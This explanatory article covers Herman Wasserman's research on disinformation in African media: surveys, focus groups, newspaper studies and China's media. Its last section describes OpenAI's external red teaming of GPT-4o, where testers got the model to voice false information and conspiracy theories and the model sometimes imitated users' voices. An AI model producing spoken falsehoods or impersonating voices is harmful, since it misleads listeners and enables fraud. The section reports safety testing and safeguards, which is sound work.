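# Herman Wasserman on AI, disinformation and African media

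## Wasserman's career and his explanation of disinformation in Africa

Herman Wasserman is a South African media scholar who studies how false information spreads in African societies and how people there respond to it. He is professor of journalism at Stellenbosch University and directs its Centre for Information Integrity in Africa. His central argument is that people believe false stories because of their society's history and inequalities, and because they have reasons to distrust the press. In his view, social media amplify falsehoods but do not explain why people believe them.

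Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention of the person who shares it. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive. Information integrity is the condition in which people can find accurate, reliable information and deception does not distort public debate. Wasserman defines misinformation slightly more narrowly. In *Lessons from the Global South on how to counter harmful information*, his article in The Conversation summarising a large project, he uses the term only when the sharer means no harm. He also uses "malinformation" for material, true or false, that someone shares to cause harm, often by publishing what was meant to stay private. He groups misinformation, disinformation and malinformation with rumour, hate speech and conspiracy theories under the term "information disorder".

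### From newspaper reporter to media scholar

Wasserman began studying at Stellenbosch University in 1990. In *Making media matter* (2024), his inaugural lecture as professor there, he recalled learning of Nelson Mandela's release from the printed front page of the Afrikaans daily *Die Burger*. According to the university's *Herman Wasserman new chair of Journalism at SU* (2022), he took a first degree in 1992, an honours degree in journalism in 1995 and a doctorate in literature in 2000. He worked as a journalist for the publisher Media24 before his academic career. He taught journalism at Stellenbosch from 2002 to 2007 and held posts at Newcastle and Sheffield in Britain and at Rhodes University in South Africa.

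In 2015 he moved from Rhodes to the University of Cape Town to run its Centre for Film and Media Studies. According to Stellenbosch, that term ended in 2020, while the University of Cape Town's *CFMS Bids Farewell to Prof. Herman Wasserman* (2022) gives 2019. He returned to Stellenbosch as chair of journalism in January 2023. The biography printed with his lecture lists OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, among the organisations he has advised, along with UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the fact-checker Africa Check.

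In 2010 Wasserman published a book on South African tabloids, particularly the *Daily Sun*, a township paper that sold around 500,000 copies a day when it launched. Much of the established press looked down on such papers. Wasserman wanted to know what readers got from them, and he later asked the same question about "fake news".

### "Fake News from Africa"

Wasserman's article "Fake News from Africa: Panics, Politics and Paradigms" appeared online in 2017 and in a 2020 issue of the journal *Journalism*. Ponono's *Fake news, alternative facts, fiction, faction* (2020) follows the article's reasoning closely and applies it to South African politics.

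Wasserman argues that by 2017 "fake news" no longer meant only fabricated reports. People also used the term to dismiss positions they disliked, and established media used it for marginal outlets that broke with professional norms. He says the outcry over fake news drew on an older fear among journalists and politicians that digital media would damage democracy by enclosing people in "echo chambers" where they meet only their own opinions. Sociologists call such a reaction a moral panic, meaning public indignation at a supposed threat to social order, whether or not the indignation matches the size of the threat.

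Mainstream journalists disparage the tabloids, which print some far-fetched stories, but tabloid readers often trust them and find them useful in daily life. Popular music and soap operas have also long carried political information that official channels left out. Dubious news sites might similarly attract readers by offering something the mainstream press does not. Wasserman concludes that news, whether "fake" or "real", can be understood only in the setting where people produce and consume it.

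Explanations of disinformation borrowed from America and Europe go wrong for African cases because much of Africa did not have the trusted, independent press that social media is said to have undermined. Those explanations usually start in 2016, with the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. Mainstream outlets south of the Sahara have long struggled for independence, and state control through ownership or suppression remains strong, as Wasserman and Madrid-Morales (2018) pointed out. Dani Madrid-Morales, then at the University of Houston, is Wasserman's most frequent co-author on the subject.

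Wasserman explained the history to a science journalist, Derome, in *Disinformation in Africa*. Colonial authorities controlled journalism tightly, so people used rumour, songs, jokes and satire as parallel channels to undercut the official version and support political struggles. After independence, many governments kept tight control of journalism. The 1990s brought some liberalisation, but repression of journalists continued, and many people still mistrust even legitimate, independent media. In this setting, turning to rumour can be a habit people learned when official news was unreliable. A satirical story can be political comment that its readers never took literally, and a researcher who classifies it as false misses its purpose.

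In the 2024 lecture, Wasserman said, "Facts only become truths in context." He attributed disinformation more to social attitudes and political polarisation than to a shortage of correct information, which implies that corrections alone will achieve little.

The tabloid comparison is limited because the *Daily Sun* was a real newspaper with a known publisher, while a network of fake Twitter accounts hides who is speaking and who is paying. That concealment is wrong in itself, however well the message suits its audience. Explaining why people welcome a story should not become a defence of the people who planted it.

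### From Africa to the Global South

Wasserman and Madrid-Morales widened the argument in an edited book, *Disinformation in the Global South* (2022). The "Global South" here means Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and much of Asia, grouped by their weaker position in the world economy and in research. According to Zweig's (2023) review, the book's overarching theme is that disinformation thrives in these regions mainly because of problems older than the internet, many of them legacies of colonial rule.

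The chapter by Katrien Pype and Sébastien Maluta Makaya gives an example from Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, where residents are so used to political lying that they have coined words for it. Another review, *Addressing Disinformation In The Global South* (Davison, 2022), reports that one of these words is "mendelism", a skill that members of parliament supposedly learn on the job. In Chile, Ingrid Bachmann, Daniela Grassau and Claudia Labarca trace the falsehoods that circulated during the 2019 protests to the Pinochet dictatorship, which left the public deeply distrustful of the media. In Kenya, however, Melissa Tully found that many of the people she studied knew they were being lied to and answered with humour and satire.

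In his 2022 BusinessLIVE essay *Fighting back against the global information disorder*, Wasserman wrote that the first lesson he drew from the book was that disinformation in the South often came before similar disinformation in the North. He took his examples from the foreword by Guy Berger of UNESCO. Organised trolling of independent journalists in the Philippines preceded similar attacks in the United States, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica practised its methods in many other countries before the Brexit and Trump campaigns.

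While the book was in preparation, Wasserman also led a mapping project for Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder. The grant was about US$314,000 over 2021 and 2022, according to Pandemic PACT's *Confronting the challenges of information disorder*. Four organisations did the regional work, according to the University of Cape Town's *Information disorder report harnesses Global South responses* (2022): Research ICT Africa, InternetLab in Latin America and the Caribbean, LIRNEasia in Asia, and Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism in the Middle East and North Africa. They set out to record who was countering information disorder in each region and how.

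The teams sorted the responses into four kinds:

- monitoring and fact-checking
- laws and regulation
- measures aimed at production and distribution, including automated detection
- measures aimed at audiences, such as media literacy campaigns

These resemble the responses found elsewhere in the world, but the organisations stood out for how often they combined them with other causes. Africa Check and the West African group Dubawa pair fact-checking with media literacy. AlSur, a Latin American consortium, links the quality of information to internet access, surveillance and data protection. According to *Information Disorders in Africa* (Timcke, Orembo and Hlomani, 2023), a bibliography for the successor project, the main finding was that organisations in the South treat information disorder as a problem on many levels, embedded in social, political and economic conditions.

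Fact-checking groups had multiplied, but many were short of money and some reported threats. Automated detection of disinformation was rare. Governments were often sources of it themselves, and in most of the Arab countries studied, accusations of "fake news" served as a pretext for silencing critics.

The mapping describes activity but does not show that it works. The abstract of the University of Cape Town's 256-page report, *Meeting the Challenges of Information Disorder in the Global South* (2022), says knowledge "remains fragmented and partial" on matters including the success rate of interventions. Research ICT Africa's *Meeting the challenges of information disorder in the Global South* acknowledges that, in the African part, people working offline were hard to find and French-speaking countries barely figured because most of the literature was in English. A follow-up volume, LIRNEasia's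 *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South* (2026), opens with an overview by Meli Ncube, Wasserman and Ruhiya Seward, then turns to the economic weakness of journalism.

### The Bell Pottinger campaign

A South African case shows how a deceptive campaign can exploit a justified complaint. In January 2016 Oakbay Investments, a company owned by the wealthy Gupta family, hired the London public relations firm Bell Pottinger to look after the family's reputation, according to Leigh Day's *South African journalists launch UK defamation action over Bell Pottinger* (2018). Leigh Day is a law firm that represented three journalists the campaign had targeted. The Guptas were accused of "state capture", or using their closeness to President Jacob Zuma to steer public appointments and contracts.

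Plaut (2023) writes in *In case we forget* that Duduzane Zuma, the president's son, who worked for Oakbay, reportedly asked for a message along the lines of "economic emancipation or whatever". The brief mainly required that ordinary people identify with the message and feel united by it. It came to be expressed as "white monopoly capital", which the Guptas' critics were soon accused of serving. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bell Pottinger "incited racial hatred" in South Africa* (2017) identified dozens of fake Twitter accounts that used the names and pictures of real users and amplified the accusation.

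Part of the message was based on fact. Nearly three decades after apartheid, income gaps in South Africa still ran mostly along racial lines, and DFRLab's *Paid influencers and sockpuppets drove social media campaign targeting South African banks* (2021) gives this as the reason racialised narratives work so well there. Suspicion of the press also had some basis. When police shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana in 2012, the most visible sources in the early coverage were businesses, risk-assessment firms and financial groups, according to a study by Jane Duncan that Ponono discusses. A reader might reasonably have concluded that the newspapers spoke for the rich. The message was deceptive because it presented journalists investigating the Guptas as agents of white capital, which made the evidence of looting look like another move by the old elite.

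Bell Pottinger exploited racial divisions that already existed in South Africa. The Mail & Guardian made this point against South Africans who blamed the firm for the country's racial tensions, and added that false news works best when it contains a little truth. Tobacco Tactics' *Bell Pottinger* records that the British public relations trade association expelled the firm for five years in September 2017, after a complaint from the opposition Democratic Alliance.

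Wasserman himself discusses the case briefly. His BusinessLIVE essay describes a campaign to exploit racial polarisation and socioeconomic inequality, and in the 2024 lecture he called it South Africa's best-known example of disinformation in political life. Ponono gives a longer reading in the spirit of "Fake News from Africa", asking why people offered two versions of the world would choose either.

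The case supports Wasserman's account of why such a story finds an audience, but that account does not explain the campaign's timing. South Africa was just as unequal in 2010, so the campaign's arrival in 2016 is better explained by a rich client in trouble. A receptive audience also doesn't prove that the campaign had a large effect. Scott Timcke, a political economist at Research ICT Africa, told Derome that he had yet to see evidence that highly partisan videos change beliefs, and thought they mostly confirm what viewers already think. If that is true here, Bell Pottinger succeeded by giving people who were already angry a convenient target.

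### Local context and comparison

Like Wasserman, the African studies editorial *“Fake News” and Cyber-Propaganda in Sub-Saharan Africa* argues for starting from local conditions, and it objects to using a "Western gaze" to understand a global phenomenon. Their case is strong, because more than 70% of the studies in a 2024 review of misinformation interventions used American samples, according to DW Akademie's *Tips for tackling disinformation in the Global South*. Wasserman also rejects the idea that the South is inherently more vulnerable to disinformation. He told DW Akademie that polarisation, crises and social conflict create the conditions for disinformation.

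But if every case depends on its own history, it is hard to apply lessons from one country to another. According to Emmer (2023), in *Disinformation in the Global South*, the book's editors use their own chapter to call for larger studies and more thorough data collection, and to warn against simply importing Western concepts. These demands are in tension, since a large comparative study needs some concepts that apply everywhere.

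Two chapters of the book suggest how to compare countries. Ozan Kuru and colleagues compared WhatsApp users in Singapore, Turkey and the United States, and found that trust in fellow group members helps explain how misinformation spreads. Jose Mari Hall Lanuza and Cleve Arguelles compared the media systems of eleven Southeast Asian countries, using a framework first devised for Western ones. Both sets of findings can be applied elsewhere because the researchers studied a particular mechanism or institution across several countries, and these are much easier to compare than whole national histories.

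One reviewer, Hatfield, suggested in *Disinformation in the Global South: Why Context Matters* that the contextual approach may also fit the North, and Ponono had already applied it to Trump's voters. This wider use strengthens the theory but weakens the case for treating the South as distinct. Wasserman himself has cautioned against treating the South as uniform. The African evidence is also more limited than the word "Africa" implies, since the bibliography by Timcke and colleagues covers work in English and concentrates on Kenya, South Africa and Zimbabwe.

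Zweig, who admired the book, thought nearly all its contributors underrated Russia, whose state media present the Kremlin as an anticolonial power. Timcke, by contrast, has doubts about foreign influence. Wasserman has since studied the subject directly, surveying people in four countries with Madrid-Morales and Saifuddin Ahmed about anti-colonial sentiment and their acceptance of such narratives (Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and Ahmed, 2024, in *The Geopolitics of Disinformation*). By measuring anti-colonial sentiment, the survey allows the influence of local history to be compared across countries.

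## What his surveys, focus groups and newspaper studies found

In 2018, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales surveyed people online in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa to begin checking whether distrust of the press and false stories occur together, as they should if distrust helps such stories to spread. With various co-authors, Wasserman has also held focus groups with students, analysed South African newspapers' coverage of COVID-19, and studied how African audiences regard China and its media.

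### The three-country survey

Wasserman and Madrid-Morales published the full results in 2019 as "An Exploratory Study of 'Fake News' and Media Trust". They surveyed 1,847 people in two rounds. They considered recruiting through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but it had too few users in the three countries. Madrid-Morales and Wasserman (2022) note in *How effective are Chinese media in shaping audiences' attitudes towards China?* that they used Splendid Research, a European firm with panels of paid survey respondents.

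The survey reused questions that the Pew Research Center had put to about 1,000 Americans in 2016. The main results appear in the University of Houston's *'Fake news,' diminishing media trust and the role of social media* (2019):

| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | United States (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe they see false political news fairly regularly | 90% | 93% | 76% | 71% |
| Hardly ever or never see it | 3% | 2% | 8% | 19% |
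| Have shared a political story they knew was made up | 29% | 18% | 25% | 14% |

The two researchers had already described the first round, with 755 respondents, in a 2018 article for The Conversation. Nigerians trusted the media least, with average scores below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Kenyans and Nigerians trusted international media most, South Africans trusted local media most, and social media was trusted least in all three countries. More than two-thirds of respondents in each country thought members of the public had a lot of responsibility for stopping false news. Social media companies came next and government last.

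Many more people said they had shared a false story unknowingly than knowingly. In that first round, 38% of Kenyans, 28% of Nigerians and 35% of South Africans said they had passed on a story that later turned out to be made up, compared with 16% of Americans. Some early figures changed after the second round. About a quarter of Nigerians in the first round admitted to knowingly sharing false stories, but only 18% did in the final results. The first round had roughly 250 people per country, so a change of that size is not surprising.

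The journal article reports a significant link between higher perceived exposure to disinformation and lower media trust in South Africa. This result is the most important for Wasserman's theory and the most often overstated. The Houston release and the 2018 article describe the link without limiting it to one country. The direction of causation is also uncertain. The 2018 article suggests that false news is reducing trust, whereas Wasserman's historical argument treats belief in false stories as partly a result of existing distrust. People who already distrust journalists will probably also label more of what they read as fake, and that alone could produce the correlation.

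Perceived exposure is a poor measure of how much false material people see. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as made up, and Wasserman had argued a year earlier that people call positions they dislike "fake news". Hameleers and Garnier Ortiz (2024) point out that studies measuring what people see online find only a fraction of it inaccurate or deceptive, while news users around the world say they are very worried. The Daily Cougar, the University of Houston's student newspaper, soon misread the survey, reporting that people in sub-Saharan Africa were "more likely to believe" fake news, which the survey had not measured.

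The sample is also limited because online panels reach educated people in cities, as the researchers acknowledge. The African figures look exceptional largely because they are compared with American ones. *Motivations for Sharing Misinformation* (Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 British survey in which 42.8% of social media users admitted to having shared false or inaccurate news. That is more than in any of the three African countries, though the questions may not match exactly.

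### Why students share stories they doubt

The survey measured how many people had knowingly shared a false story, but not why. To find out, Madrid-Morales and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 94 university students in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe between August 2019 and January 2020. Each country had one undergraduate and one postgraduate group. Moderators asked students in their own classes to help find volunteers from other departments. They described the event as a discussion of news consumption in general, so that participants would not arrive thinking about fake news.

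Each group saw two hoaxes from an Africa Check database: a tweet about plastic rice from China and a Facebook post about harmful radiation from mobile phones. Later the moderators showed them a false political story chosen for their country. Kenyans saw a story from a poorly edited blog, with no clear byline, announcing that the opposition politician Raila Odinga was "Person of the Year in Africa".

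Most students recognised the plastic rice story as false. They looked at follower counts, punctuation, page layout and whether a mainstream outlet had carried the news. A few thought the blue verification tick beside the invented user's name was reason enough to share it at once. But students often shared stories even when they doubted them. One Zambian undergraduate argued that waiting to verify could cost lives, and that a false warning "will harm no one". In an article based on the same research, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales add that students feared their relationships would suffer if they kept quiet about a danger that turned out to be real. Students in all six countries expressed this sense of civic duty, which extended to terrorism, scams and political violence as well as health.

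Students reacted differently to political stories. Most said politics did not interest them and they would not share the item. Those who would share it wanted to support their side, start an argument or get a laugh. One Zimbabwean postgraduate said they would be forwarding it as a joke, so they would not need to check it. Others in Zimbabwe worried about losing their reputation as a reliable source, or about someone monitoring their WhatsApp messages. The researchers found no sign of the "need for chaos" that Danish and American research had identified as a motive for spreading hostile political rumours. They saw a closer match with older African traditions of satire.

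The 29% of Kenyans who said in the 2019 survey that they had knowingly shared made-up news cannot all be counted as spreading disinformation, because some of them had no wish to deceive anyone. Both a paid propagandist and a student who forwarded a ridiculous story about the president to amuse friends would have to answer yes to that question.

Media literacy means the skills needed to judge where a message comes from and whether to believe it. Much teaching of it consists of showing people how to spot warning signs, which these students could already do, but their reasoning about consequences was weak. A lesson might do better to address the claim that a false alarm hurts nobody. The Zambian discussion included a counterexample, in which another student responded to the rice hoax by wondering whether the Chinese wanted "to kill all of us" and take the country. Madrid-Morales and colleagues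 are more cautious and call for research into what African students think media literacy is.

A newer study by Africa Check, *Testing the fault lines*, has similar findings. It combines an analysis of fake election content with focus groups of media studies students in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal. Sithole writes in *Study shows how election disinformation exposed deep social faultlines* that even highly media-literate students remained vulnerable.

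Focus groups record what people say in front of others. The students were predicting what they would do with a post while a researcher watched, and "I wanted to warn my family" is a more flattering reason for sharing it than carelessness. They also blamed parents and grandparents for spreading most falsehoods, but the study included no older people. Two groups per country, some with only five members, are too few to establish national differences. *Who is Responsible for Stopping the Spread of Misinformation?* (Tully, Madrid-Morales and colleagues, 2022), which Wasserman also co-authored, expanded the research to 36 groups in six countries and examined what audiences expect of institutions.

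### COVID-19 on South African front pages

Wasserman's theory puts part of the blame on a press that fails its readers, so newspaper content matters too. For *South African newspaper coverage of COVID-19*, Wasserman, Chuma and colleagues (2021) collected all 681 front-page stories about the pandemic in 11 English-language papers from 1 March to 30 May 2020. The papers ranged from the Mail & Guardian and Business Day to regional dailies and the tabloid Sunday Sun.

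They coded each story for tone, sources and several other features, and summarised the results for The Conversation:

- 47.79% were alarmist, which the team defined as negative in tone, fearful and emotional in language, focused on worst cases and short of information that would help readers reduce their risk.
- 55% were negative, offering little sense that individuals could do anything.
- 72% were episodic, meaning that they reported an event without exploring its background.
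- 81.86% gave no health information or advice on avoiding infection.
- 3.23% debunked a myth or rumour.

Government officials appeared in 49.49% of the stories, and three-quarters of those officials were men. The pattern resembles the Marikana coverage discussed earlier, which quoted institutional sources but mostly left out the voices of the people affected.

A story that lacks practical advice or is negative is more likely to count as alarmist, so the first figure partly repeats the second and fourth. Front pages also suit breaking news better than health advice, which editors may have placed on inside pages. And in April 2020 it was reasonable to report the worst case. The authors accept that the conventions of hard news explain much of the tone. They did not survey readers, and they say only that the coverage could have added to public anxiety.

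Bosch and Wasserman found that the Daily Sun, a tabloid outside the sample of 11, put the pandemic in context and concentrated on how it affected ordinary people. That fits Wasserman's older argument that tabloids earn trust by being useful. It also makes the front-page results hard to attribute to sensational journalism in general, since the paper with the most sensational reputation did better on this point.

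Wasserman's newspaper study treats debunking as part of a newsroom's ordinary work, and the 3.23% figure as a failure to do enough of it. But in their 2018 article, he and Madrid-Morales wrote that educating audiences about fake news was not enough and that media organisations would have to work hard to repair their relationship with the public. *Social media users in South Africa and Kenya trust science* (Wasserman and Madrid-Morales, 2021) gave them some support, reporting that people who trusted science still shared COVID-19 hoaxes. A fact-check that cites good science may convince such people without changing their habit of forwarding warnings.

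### China, its media and the pandemic

In his work on China, Wasserman examines whether a foreign power can gain influence over African opinion by expanding its media. Chinese state outlets have grown quickly on the continent. The broadcaster CGTN, formerly CCTV, has its African newsroom in Nairobi, and in 2013 Chinese investors took a 20% stake in South Africa's Independent Media. Critics feared for press freedom, but most had no evidence about audiences.

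For *How Influential Are Chinese Media in Africa?*, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales (2018) held three focus groups in South Africa and four in Kenya, with 61 media and communication students in total. When asked where they got their daily news, only one student named a Chinese source. The researchers then played two reports on the 2014–15 Ebola outbreak, one from Al Jazeera and one from CGTN, with the logos cropped out. Groups at three universities preferred the Chinese report because it included the government's side and showed what officials were doing about the disease. Groups at the other three found the Chinese report too official and preferred Al Jazeera's. Both preferences appeared in each country.

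One postgraduate at the University of Cape Town called the unlabelled CGTN clip objective and responsible. When she learned its source, she described the channel as propaganda and insisted that the report must have come from a London news agency, though a CGTN reporter had made it. Others in her group conceded that they would have judged the clip more harshly with the logo showing. The exercise used a single pair of clips and had no comparison group that saw the logos from the start, so the size of the effect is unknown. It shows that people's opinion of a source can decide their opinion of the content, which matters for anyone hoping to correct a rumour through an outlet the audience dislikes.

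Madrid-Morales and Wasserman's 2022 article draws on a later, larger survey, with 5,876 online responses from three rounds between late 2017 and 2021. The last round left out Nigeria for lack of money. The share of South Africans who had watched CGTN for news in the past week rose from 1.6% to 7.1%. In Kenya it rose from about 5.5% to 6.3%, and in Nigeria from 6.3% to 11% by 2020. The BBC reached more than 30% in all three countries.

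Opinion of China fell when the pandemic began and then partly recovered. On a scale from 0 to 4, the Kenyan average fell from 2.22 to 1.72 and then rose to 1.94, while the South African average fell from 1.74 to 1.54 and then rose to 1.69. In the 2021 data, each additional Chinese outlet a person used was associated with a score about 0.18 higher, after allowing for age, education and general media habits. The authors acknowledge that this does not establish cause, but they also call it "a logical conclusion" that exposure improves attitudes. Their Cape Town focus group suggests that the effect may run the other way, because if people judge Chinese news by what they already think of China, those who like the country would be more likely to watch it.

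The pandemic also produced false claims about China. For *What motivated the sharing of disinformation about China and Covid-19?* (2024), Wasserman and Madrid-Morales surveyed 970 Kenyans and 991 South Africans online in April 2020, with quotas for age, gender and region. They suspected that social media users might make China a scapegoat for their frustrations. Average agreement with conspiracy theories about the virus's origin was 2.11 in Kenya and 2.05 in South Africa, again on a scale from 0 to 4. An average so close to the midpoint is hard to interpret, because it could reflect a mix of firm believers and firm sceptics or many people with no opinion.

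Kenyans and South Africans both thought better of the United States than of China overall, but rated China's handling of the outbreak above America's. Some 38% of Kenyans and 33% of South Africans strongly agreed that it was racist to speak of a "Chinese coronavirus" or "Wuhan disease", while 49% of Kenyans and 39% of South Africans strongly agreed that stopping immigration was one of the best ways to slow the virus. The chapter groups both items under xenophobic responses, although many governments had just closed their borders and some respondents who favoured stopping immigration may have been endorsing official policy.

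Wasserman connects these questions to BRICS, the grouping of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. South Africa joined in 2010, and Madrid-Morales and colleagues argue that membership has drawn it diplomatically towards China and Russia. They therefore predicted that South Africans would be more receptive than other Africans to narratives those two states favour, such as the claim that NATO caused the war in Ukraine. For the survey mentioned earlier, they questioned 4,613 people in Angola, Ethiopia, South Africa and Zambia in late 2022. Support for these narratives was high in South Africa, but it was also high in Ethiopia, which did not then belong to BRICS, so membership cannot be the whole explanation.

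Wasserman and his co-authors found only limited evidence that the news people consumed affected whether they accepted these narratives. They conclude that geopolitical shifts and domestic disputes together shape African opinion. The Independent Media purchase illustrates the role of domestic disputes. South African journalists worried less about Beijing than about the new owner, Iqbal Survé, and his closeness to the ruling African National Congress. They took the Chinese money as confirmation of that tie.

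### Where the methods disagree

The three-country survey found low trust in the media, but the students in the 2019–20 focus groups were not hostile to journalists. They named outlets they relied on, including the Nation in Kenya, Channels TV in Nigeria and the BBC, and used them to check what they saw on WhatsApp. The difference may come from the question asked, since someone can give "the media" a poor score and still depend on one newspaper. Wasserman claims that Africans turn to rumour because they distrust the press. That explanation holds only if they trust no outlet enough to check a rumour against it, which the student evidence does not show.

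Kenyans were the most likely in the survey to admit sharing political stories they knew were false, yet the Kenyan students seemed among the least willing to share political news at all. Ten or twenty students are too few to overturn a national figure, even one from an online panel, but the mismatch is a good reason not to use the students' stated motives to explain the survey result.

The studies of foreign media also seem to conflict. In 2018 Wasserman and Madrid-Morales doubted political communication scholar Catie Snow Bailard's earlier finding that the spread of Chinese media had improved African opinion of China. Their own 2022 survey then found a positive association, while the four-country survey found that news consumption had little effect on beliefs about world politics. These results are compatible if Chinese media reach a small audience that is already friendly to China. To test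 that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign them to watch different channels.

The audience studies agree that people often share things they are unsure about, for social reasons. But all the participants were online, at university or both, so this finding covers a narrow part of each population. The studies include few rural radio listeners. Their sharing figures also depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Unfried and Priebe tried to avoid this problem in online surveys in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda, where they examined actual sharing of false claims about vaccines and separated deliberate from accidental cases. A similar design could also distinguish political stories shared as jokes from those shared to deceive.

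## The outside testing of GPT-4o in which he took part

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) lists Wasserman and Madrid-Morales among the red teamers who helped test GPT-4o, a model that accepts text, images, audio and video and can hold a spoken conversation. Red teamers try to make a model behave badly so that its developer can find and reduce faults. A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model and what risks it found.

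The credit gives little detail about what either man did. OpenAI lists the testers alphabetically, attributes no finding to either of them, and says that taking part "is not an endorsement" of its deployment plans or policies. Neither appears to have published an account of what he tested. Their research together suggests they tested the model on misinformation, but they could also have tested it on bias or political use.

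Confidentiality agreements may explain the silence. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* reports that OpenAI usually asks red teamers to sign non-disclosure agreements covering some details of the faults they find. The article draws on interviews with four people who tested the company's models, two of whom asked to remain anonymous because of these agreements. OpenAI pays its testers, though some decline the money.

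### How the testing worked

More than 100 outside testers took part between early March and late June 2024. According to OpenAI, they came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen red teamers of the earlier GPT-4 and found that they were largely based in the United States and Europe. The GPT-4o group looks broader, but the totals do not show how many testers knew African countries well.

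The work had four phases. Ten people began with unfinished versions of the model, limited to single exchanges. Thirty then tried versions with early safeguards, and 65 held longer conversations with versions that had better safeguards. In the last phase, 65 testers spoke to near-final versions through the iPhone app, as a customer would. These numbers add up to 170, so some people probably worked in more than one phase. One tester told Sherwood News they had tried five or six versions over three months, with particular functions to check in each.

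Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain how the company uses testers' findings. Testers usually record the prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem and how serious they think it is. OpenAI staff then decide whether an existing policy forbids the answer. If no policy covers it, they can write one or change how they want the model to behave.

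The testers' prompts can also become an automated test. After red teamers found gaps in the image generator DALL-E 3 in areas such as misleading images, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. A classifier (a program that sorts material into categories) then checked whether the system refused or safely reworded each request. OpenAI can easily rerun such a test on later versions.

The clearest example of a fault leading to a safeguard involved GPT-4o's voice. On rare occasions during testing, the model began imitating the user's voice. The same ability could help someone impersonate a public figure. OpenAI trained the model to keep to preset voices recorded with actors, and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the voice changes. The classifier caught every meaningful change in OpenAI's internal tests, but it could also cut off harmless conversations, particularly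 in languages other than English.

### Spoken falsehoods and persuasion

Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Earlier models had done the same in text. The testers were newly concerned that a false claim might persuade more people, or do more harm, when spoken, especially if a user had told the model to speak with emotion.

OpenAI put this among the problems for which safeguards were "nascent or still in development", and described no dedicated filter like the one for voices. It pointed to its usage policies, which forbid intentionally deceiving others. That rule applies to a propagandist, but not to someone who asks for a dramatic audio warning because they believe the danger is real, as some of Wasserman's focus-group students might.

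OpenAI also referred readers to its persuasion experiments. For text, it compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations with professional writers' articles on selected political topics. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writing in three of twelve cases. OpenAI therefore rated text just inside its "medium" risk band.

The voice experiment measured changes in hypothetical party preferences among more than 3,800 people, all in American states without a close Senate race. GPT-4o's audio clips were 78% as effective as clips recorded by humans, and its conversations were 65% as effective as talking to a person. A week later the effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for the conversations and -0.72% for the clips. This fits Timcke's doubt that partisan videos change beliefs. OpenAI rated voice as "low" risk.

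The experiments do not resolve the testers' concern about hearing a claim compared with reading it. OpenAI compared the model with humans and used different methods for text and voice, so the results cannot show which medium persuades more. It also measured political opinions, not belief in false statements. A voice with 78% of a human's effect could still be useful to a propagandist if it cost far less than hiring speakers.

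The American sample is weak evidence about African audiences because participants were asked about parties they already knew, in a country with its own party loyalties and media. If Wasserman is right, the effect of a false message depends on local grievances and on how much people trust its apparent source. A voice note forwarded by a relative in Lagos might therefore persuade more than an anonymous clip in a survey.

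African audiences could also be harder to persuade. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent, which might expose a model posing as a local speaker. The ratio of the model's effect to a human's is the result most likely to hold elsewhere, because both were tested on the same audience, but even that depends on how well the model uses the language.

### Results in five African languages

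OpenAI worked with three outside researchers, David Adelani, Jonas Kgomo and Ed Bayes, to test GPT-4o in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. They used translations of two English tests, ARC-Easy and TruthfulQA. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. All the tests were in text, so they don't measure the model's speech in these languages.

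The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model:

| | ARC-Easy, GPT-3.5 Turbo | ARC-Easy, GPT-4o | TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | TruthfulQA, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3 | 94.8 | 53.6 | 81.4 |
| Amharic | 6.1 | 71.4 | 26.1 | 55.4 |
| Hausa | 26.1 | 75.4 | 29.1 | 59.2 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 59.1 |
| Swahili | 62.1 | 86.5 | 40.0 | 64.4 |
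| Yoruba | 27.3 | 65.8 | 28.3 | 51.1 |

The card's prose contradicts these figures. It gives Hausa a rise from 6.1% to 71.4% on ARC-Easy, but in the table those are the Amharic scores, and Hausa rises from 26.1% to 75.4%. The table is almost certainly right. The prose also puts GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap between English and Hausa at roughly 54 points, which matches only the table's Hausa score. In *Uhura*, a later paper by the same collaborators (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o scored 75.5% in Hausa and 72.7% in Amharic.

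OpenAI also writes that GPT-4o narrows the gap with English consistently across all the languages on both tests. That holds for ARC-Easy. On TruthfulQA, the gap between English and Yoruba grew from 25.3 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30.3 with GPT-4o, and the Swahili gap grew from 13.6 to 17, because scores rose in both languages but rose more in English. Compared with GPT-4, a more recent predecessor, GPT-4o did narrow the gap in every language.

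A third test measured reading comprehension using new questions written with fluent speakers. GPT-4o scored 59.4% in Hausa, 60.5% in Yoruba and 44.2% in Amharic. The Amharic test had only 77 questions, and GPT-4o answered two more of them correctly than GPT-4 did.

TruthfulQA is the test closest to Wasserman's subject, since it covers false beliefs about health, law, finance and politics. But Bayes and colleagues acknowledge that both translated tests lean heavily towards American and European topics. A model that scores well in Hausa can avoid largely Western misconceptions in that language, but it may still fail to recognise the plastic rice hoax or a false story about a Nigerian politician.

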